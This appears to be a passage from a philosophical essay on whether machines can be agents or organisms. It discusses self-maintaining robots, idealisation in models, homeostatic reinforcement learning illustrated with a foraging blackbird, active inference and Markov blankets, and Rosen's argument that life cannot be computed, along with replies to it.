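Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, also reject limiting agency to living bodies. They look for what all agents have in common, whatever their material or origin, and want to judge descriptions of agency by whether those descriptions are testable and lead to the discovery of new capabilities. On that approach, researchers would have to determine by experiment, rather than by definition, whether a machine is an agent.

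### A robot with something to lose

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already does something to keep itself running. If it doesn't reach the charger, though, it merely stops, and its owner can recharge it a year later. An AI agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would be in much the same position, because somebody could restore it from a copy after the money ran out.

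In 2000, Di Paolo experimented with a deeper kind of self-regulation in simulated robots, which he had artificially evolved to approach lights. Each robot had a small neural network whose connections changed only when the activity of its neurons left a set range. When he swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, they at first moved away from the light, but after a long period of adjustment many of them approached it again. No reward guided this recovery. Evolution had favoured networks that were stable while the robots approached lights, so after the swap the connections tended to keep changing until the old behaviour returned.

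These robots restored their own stability, so they resemble organisms more than a learner with a fixed reward does. But Di Paolo had chosen the range that counted as stable, and a robot that left it did not start to break down. The robots maintained a way of behaving rather than their bodies. This matters more if Barandiaran and colleagues are right that a self-sustaining network of habits could be an agent.

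In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed research into robots with vulnerable bodies. They suggested using soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage to itself and would have to keep its body within safe limits. A soft robot could tear under knocks that would not damage a hard one.

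| System | Does its activity keep it going? | Does it make its own parts? | What follows if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | No | It goes out |
| Autogen, as modelled | Yes, after damage | Yes | Its molecules disperse |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | It breaks down |
| Robot that finds its charger | Yes | No | It stops until someone recharges it |
| Di Paolo's simulated robots | It restores their behaviour, not their bodies | No | Their connections go on changing |
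| Man and Damasio's proposed robot | Yes | Only if it can repair itself | Damage accumulates |

To have organisational closure, a robot would have to gather material and make its own parts, including the parts that make other parts. Vulnerability alone would not be enough, since a wine glass is vulnerable too. Moreno and Mossio's account gives no reason to exclude a robot that maintained itself this way and broke down when it stopped. Jaeger thinks that such a system would need new materials and a new kind of computer, and that a biological laboratory is more likely to produce it than AI research. Soto and Sonnenschein could still object that it had the wrong history.

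Suppose engineers gave this robot a reinforcement learner as its controller. If they rewarded it for staying in good repair, its reward would match a need it really had. But they could equally reward it for walking into acid, and it would learn to do that even though its body would dissolve. It would have succeeded by the standard of its reward while failing to maintain itself. Its precarious body would give it a need, but something would still have to connect that need to what it learns, as hunger and taste usually do in an animal.

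## Are the omissions harmless, and could any formal model repair them?

The blackbird's MDP leaves out hunger and taste. It also leaves out the bird's feathers, its parasites and the colour of the lawn, and nobody thinks it should include those. A model that omitted nothing would be as hard to understand as the bird itself. So the fact that a model of agency omits the body or the origin of goals is not yet an objection to it.

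Leaving something out also differs from getting it wrong on purpose. A model that never mentions feathers abstracts from them, while a model in which the bird knows the exact chance of finding a worm contains a falsehood that the modeller added to simplify the maths. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg defines idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory, as the second model does.

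Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that idealisation covers three practices, each with its own justification. Galilean idealisation temporarily simplifies a problem so that it can be solved, as when a physicist first works out a pendulum's swing without air resistance and adds the resistance later. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make the difference. In the third practice, scientists keep several incompatible models of the same thing because no single one does everything they need. The chain of moments ending at the reward in the 1997 dopamine model turned out to be a Galilean idealisation, since later researchers replaced it with more realistic states.

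Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, thinks that scientists often neither intend nor need to remove their idealisations. A model is meant to help people understand a pattern, and a falsehood can help them do that. But it can also hide what matters, so one needs a way to tell whether it does.

An obvious test is to replace the false assumption with the truth and see whether the model's predictions change much. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes how philosophers apply this test to optimality models, which explain a trait as the best available solution to some problem. Such a model can leave out migration and random changes in gene frequency and still explain the trait, if natural selection made the difference. Often nobody can build the fully realistic model needed for the comparison. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set this standard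 too high, and that physicists check their idealisations in less direct ways, including measurement and comparisons within and between models.

### As if it were maximising

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman took the more relaxed view that a hypothesis only needs to predict correctly. He gave the example of a hypothesis that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get. Leaves don't deliberate, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they will be denser on the sunny side.

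Okasha's heuristic use of agency, as in the rat that "knows" her pup will not survive, works in the same way. The biologist Alan Grafen has given it a mathematical form, in which an evolved organism is an "agent" that chooses its own characteristics to maximise some quantity, though the organism doesn't have to know any of this. He argues that when organisms affect one another's reproduction, the quantity has to be inclusive fitness, which also includes effects on relatives.

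An as-if description becomes unreliable for questions about how a system works. If someone fells a neighbouring tree and light reaches a side that used to be in shade, a leaf that really calculated, and could move, would go there at once. In fact the old leaves stay where they are, and only new growth follows the light. Friedman's hypothesis therefore predicts where the leaves will be in a few years better than where they will be tomorrow. An omission is harmless for a given question if adding the missing factor would not change the answer.

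### Three questions about a foraging bird

Suppose a blackbird can get a meal of 2 units of energy from one patch or a meal of 3 from another, for the same effort. A model without a body gives these meals rewards of 2 and 3, and predicts that the bird will choose the larger. To check the omission, we can put the body back with Keramati and Gutkin's formula, taking the square of the energy deficit as the drive:

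| Energy deficit | Reward for the meal of 2 | Reward for the meal of 3 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 27 | Larger meal |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | Larger meal |
| 2.5 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Smaller meal |

The rewards change a lot, but the choice stays the same as long as the deficit is above 2.5. For a hungry bird choosing between patches, then, the body can be left out. (Even a nearly full bird has no reason to prefer the smaller meal if it can leave some of the larger one.)

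The body matters more when predicting how much the bird will eat after a day without food. A model in which every worm gives a reward of 1 predicts that a starved bird and a full one will both keep eating forever. If the model includes the drive and each worm supplies 1 unit, a bird with a deficit of 6 gets rewards of 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 from its first six worms. It then stops, because the seventh would bring a reward of −1. A bird with a deficit of 2 stops after two worms.

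Here the omission changes the answer, but the modeller can repair it by adding the deficit to the state, so the fault is in this particular MDP rather than in MDPs generally. Long starvation may require further repairs, because it can shrink a bird's gut and limit how much the bird can digest. The modeller can add gut size to the state too, once someone has discovered that it matters.

Explaining how an animal comes to use a new kind of food is much harder. In the 1920s, people in Britain noticed tits pecking through the caps of milk bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. A model whose states listed only seeds, insects and berries could not have predicted this. A modeller who added "milk bottle" to the states and "open the cap" to the actions would only be supplying the answer, like the programmers of Roli and colleagues' coconut robot.

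The test for harmless omissions is also hard to apply here. A modeller can replace a constant reward with a changing one and compare the results, but cannot do the same with the list of states and actions. The transition probabilities, rewards and values are all defined on that list, so removing it leaves nothing to compare.

A list of sensations and movements would help, because it already contains the sequence that opens a bottle, just as the robot's joint commands contained every way of cracking a coconut. A model with such a list might imply that birds that tear bark to find insects will get through thin caps sooner than birds that don't. We still couldn't predict from it that the next food would be cream. Roli and colleagues' objection is stronger against attempts to predict what animals will discover than against attempts to predict how readily they discover things.

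### Active inference

Perhaps another formalism would do better than reward. The best-known rival is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. It starts from homeostasis. A creature that stays alive spends nearly all its time within its narrow range of bodily conditions, so observations from outside that range are improbable for a creature of its kind. In the theory's terms they are surprising, and surprise has an exact definition:

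surprise = −ln p(o)

Here p(o) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to an observation o. If a bird's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, then the surprise is about 0.1 for being fed and about 2.3 for being hungry.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to reduce surprise. It can change its model to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit its model, which is action. A hungry bird that only changed its model would come to expect hunger and starve without surprise. The theory therefore needs some fixed expectations, such as being fed, which work as preferences.

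They also work very much like rewards. If we define the reward for an observation as ln p(o), the bird gets −0.1 when fed and −2.3 when hungry, and the behaviour that earns the most reward is the behaviour that brings the least surprise. What active inference adds is in the way it scores plans:

score of a plan = expected ln p(o) + expected information gain

Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about what it can't directly see. Suppose worms are equally likely to be under either of two bushes, but not both, and a bird could see which from a nearby branch. Flying to the branch brings no food, but it removes ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of uncertainty. A bird that counts information gain when scoring plans has a reason to go there even if it considers only its next move.

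An ordinary reward maximiser that plans two moves ahead will usually go to the branch too, because looking first raises its chance of finding the worms from 0.5 to 1. But if a net covered both bushes, the information would be useless, and only the bird with the extra term would still have a reason to look. A programmer can give a reinforcement learner a similar bonus for curiosity, so the two formalisms differ less in what they can express than in what they include from the start. Active inference treats perception, action and curiosity as parts of one calculation, and it connects preferences with staying alive.

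It doesn't explain where the fixed expectations come from, just as homeostatic RL doesn't explain where set points come from. Kapelko defines agency by combining two familiar intrinsic rewards, curiosity and empowerment, but somebody has to decide how much weight each gets. Kapelko also concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

Active inference also seemed to offer a boundary between agent and environment that no observer has to draw. It uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that separate two other sets statistically. If i stands for what is inside, e for what is outside and b for the blanket, then

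p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) × p(e | b)

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside by studying the inside. For a bird, the inside might be its brain, the outside might be the lawn, and the blanket might be its senses and muscles.

But things that aren't agents have blankets too. Imagine a row of dominoes that sometimes fail to topple the next one. Once you know whether the fifth has fallen, the first four don't help you predict the sixth. The fifth domino is therefore a blanket between the two ends, and nobody thinks either end is an agent. A modeller who describes a bird by its cells will also find different blankets from one who describes it by its organs. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that researchers had begun to treat a statistical tool as though it marked real boundaries. A defender can rule out the dominoes by adding conditions,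 such as requiring that the inside keep the blanket in existence, but then those conditions, rather than the blanket, distinguish agents from other things.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* makes a related objection to predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which brains minimise prediction errors. These theories often assume that the brain monitors a fixed set of channels, without explaining how a creature came to have those channels rather than others. They also start from prior probabilities without justifying them. The usual defence is that different starting points converge as evidence accumulates, but the paper argues that a creature's circumstances rarely stay stable long enough for this to happen. Evolution answers part of the objection, since it can explain why a bird has eyes and no sense of radio waves, but it is less help in explaining why a particular bird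 looked at the bottle on a particular morning.

### Rosen's argument

If every formalism needs somebody to supply its variables, the fault may lie in formal modelling itself. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued for a limit of this kind in *Life Itself* (1991). He held that an organism is "closed to efficient causation". In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) explain this to mean that an organism must itself make the catalysts it needs, and they call that part of his view uncontroversial. His conclusion that no computer can simulate such a system is disputed.

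Rosen took his vocabulary from Aristotle. If b = f(a), one can answer the question "why b?" by pointing to a, the material cause, or to f, the efficient cause. In physics, the further question "why f?" usually ends with a law of nature. In a cell the answer lies inside the cell, which makes its own enzymes. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his scheme in three equations:

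B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

In Rosen's model of the cell, metabolism uses enzymes and other machinery, f, to turn raw materials, A, into the cell's chemical network, B. A repair system, Φ, then uses B to rebuild f. Something must then rebuild Φ, and something else must rebuild that, apparently without end. Rosen ended the regress by having B, which the cell already makes, rebuild Φ.

His proof that no machine can work like this is hard to follow in the original. In 2006 Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstructed it, using a version of the diagram in which f, and not B, produces Φ:

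1. In a machine, each function belongs to its own separate part.
2. In the closed system, f has two functions, because it makes both B and Φ. If the system were a machine, f would therefore consist of two parts.
3. Φ would have to maintain both of them, so Φ would have two functions and would also consist of two parts.
4. At least one part of Φ would then have nothing to maintain it, and adding another part to do so would only start the problem again.
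5. So no machine is closed. Since Rosen counted everything that a computer can simulate as a machine in this sense, no computer can simulate an organism.

Chu and Ho reject the first step. Their example is a grid of simple cells that can carry out any computation, with each cell changing according to its neighbours' states. Suppose one half of the grid runs a machine, the other half is blank, and the two halves are then swapped. The same cell that was helping to carry out a function now does nothing. What a cell does depends on the rest of the system, so even in a machine, functions don't belong to parts in the way Rosen requires. Ordinary computers provide simpler examples, such as a single adding circuit that can work out both a sum and a location in memory.

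Chu and Ho (2007) argue in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* that the theorem also assumes that, for machines, analysing a system into its properties is the exact reverse of building it from parts. Rosen's supporters have rejected these criticisms as mistaken and irrelevant. Chu and Ho conclude that Rosen has not shown life in a computer to be impossible, and that nobody has shown it to be possible.

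### Three programs that write one another

Mossio and colleagues answered Rosen by solving his equations in a form a computer can handle. They used the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which everything is a function and any function can take any function, including itself, as input. The lambda calculus can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, used to define what "computable" means.

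Writing fA for "f applied to A", the equations become fA = B, ΦB = f and Bf = Φ. If we put the first into the third and the result into the second, only f and A remain:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

So f has to be a fixed point of the operation on the right, meaning that the operation leaves f unchanged. For example, 2 is the fixed point of "halve it and add 1". In the lambda calculus, a general recipe, usually called Y, produces a fixed point for every operation. Applying Y here gives f, and the other two follow from it.

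This solution is not very lifelike. When a computer runs it, f turns into ((fA)f)(fA), which begins with f again, so the computation never finishes. Mossio and colleagues point out that a computation that never ends is still a computation, and that Rosen may have reached his result partly by counting only computations that stop. They present their solution as a proof that solutions exist, and invite biologists to look for better ones.

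They suggest three programs, each of which writes the next. Programmers have already written such loops as puzzles. The first program prints the complete text of the second, the second prints the third, and the third prints the first. Every program in such a loop finishes running. None of them resembles a metabolism, but they show that a loop of three things, each producing the next, can be computable.

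Supporters of Rosen have also argued that his circle is impredicative, meaning that it defines a thing in terms of a collection that includes it, and that no computer can handle such definitions. Mossio and colleagues reply that his equations are only recursive, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had defended the argument from impredicativity, accepted in 2008 that impredicativity and uncomputability are not necessarily connected.

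Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Adding time loosens the circle considerably. If today's Φ and B make tomorrow's f, then

fₜ₊₁ = Φₜ(Bₜ)

and nothing has to produce itself at a single instant. A real cell avoids the problem of how the circle gets started in the same way, because it inherits working enzymes from the cell that divided to form it.

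### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and four colleagues make a different argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, and they consider it stronger than Rosen's. They claim that organisms can't be fully formalised, so that the question of whether organisms are computable doesn't even arise. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. An organism's surroundings contain an indefinite number of features that might matter, and these features have nothing in common from which one could derive them.
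2. An algorithm works only within a frame, a set of variables and rules that somebody has already specified.
3. If another algorithm chose the frame, it would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do manage to pick out what matters.
5. So they don't do it by means of an algorithm.

The paper compares this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It suggests that if mathematics can't be completely formalised, there is no reason to expect that the world can be. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Gödel proved his result about precisely defined systems and "the large world" isn't one.

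The regress in the third step is the main difficulty. It shows that an algorithm can't have chosen every frame, because some frame must come first, but not that the first one came from anything beyond computation. In the paper's own example, a bacterium distinguishes food from poison by an "evolved automatism" produced by endless trial and error among its ancestors. It never chose the frame in which sugar matters. A program could likewise start with a frame inherited from earlier programs and revise it after doing badly. Jaeger and colleagues would answer, as Roli and colleagues did about Avida, that a program only recombines what it already contains, but the regress doesn't establish that evolution does anything more.

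A blog review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that the paper considers only the classical idea of computation, and that unconventional ways of processing information might solve the problem of relevance.

The first step is also about what a limited being can write down, while the conclusion is about what organisms are. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) distinguish the claim that a computer can model a system, which is about our descriptions, from the claim that the system is a computation, which is about the system itself. Moving from the first step to the conclusion conflates the two. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine without calculating anything, although an engineer can calculate what it will do. So Jaeger and colleagues may be right that living isn't computing, but that would not prevent a computer from modelling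 a living thing.

### Simulating, predicting and being alive

At least three claims go under the heading of "organisms are not computable", and the arguments for one often don't support the others.

The strongest claim is that no computer could simulate an organism, even in principle. If a bacterium had a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them, a large enough computer could store the rule as a table, with probabilities for any chance events. So the claim can be true only if organisms have no fixed set of states, as Jaeger and colleagues believe, or something in them is infinitely fine-grained. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that mathematicians have proved that some models in physics are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about them. Every such case relies on some form of infinity, which may be an idealisation in the model, and nobody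 has shown that nature contains one.

Mossio and colleagues suspect that a full model of life might not be computable, because of the turbulent chemistry in cells and the way different levels of organisation affect one another, but they add that there is no formal argument for this yet. *Naturalizing relevance realization* accepts that algorithms can approximate aspects of organisms, and denies only that any simulation could capture everything an organism might do or evolve into.

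The claim that nobody can fully predict an organism is much easier to defend. If a small error in measuring a bird's state doubled every minute, an error of one part in a million would grow about a millionfold in 20 minutes, and the forecast would be worthless. The simulation might still behave like a blackbird, but not like the particular bird that was measured. But programs can be unpredictable too, so unpredictability doesn't set organisms apart from them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Even someone who knows every line of a program may have to run it to find out what it will do.

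The third claim, that a simulated organism is not an organism, could be true even if the other two were false. Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen about this, although they reject his proof. They explain that in a simulation, the enzymes that drive a cell's chemistry become data that something else processes. The computer's hardware, which corresponds to the reading head of a Turing machine, does all the physical work, and no program running on a machine that people have built has produced its own reading head. Even three programs that write one another still need a processor made in a factory.

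But this is a fact about how people build computers, not a theorem about machines. Rosen's distinction, like Moreno and Mossio's account, gives no reason to exclude a robot that made its own parts, as long as they included the processors controlling the work.
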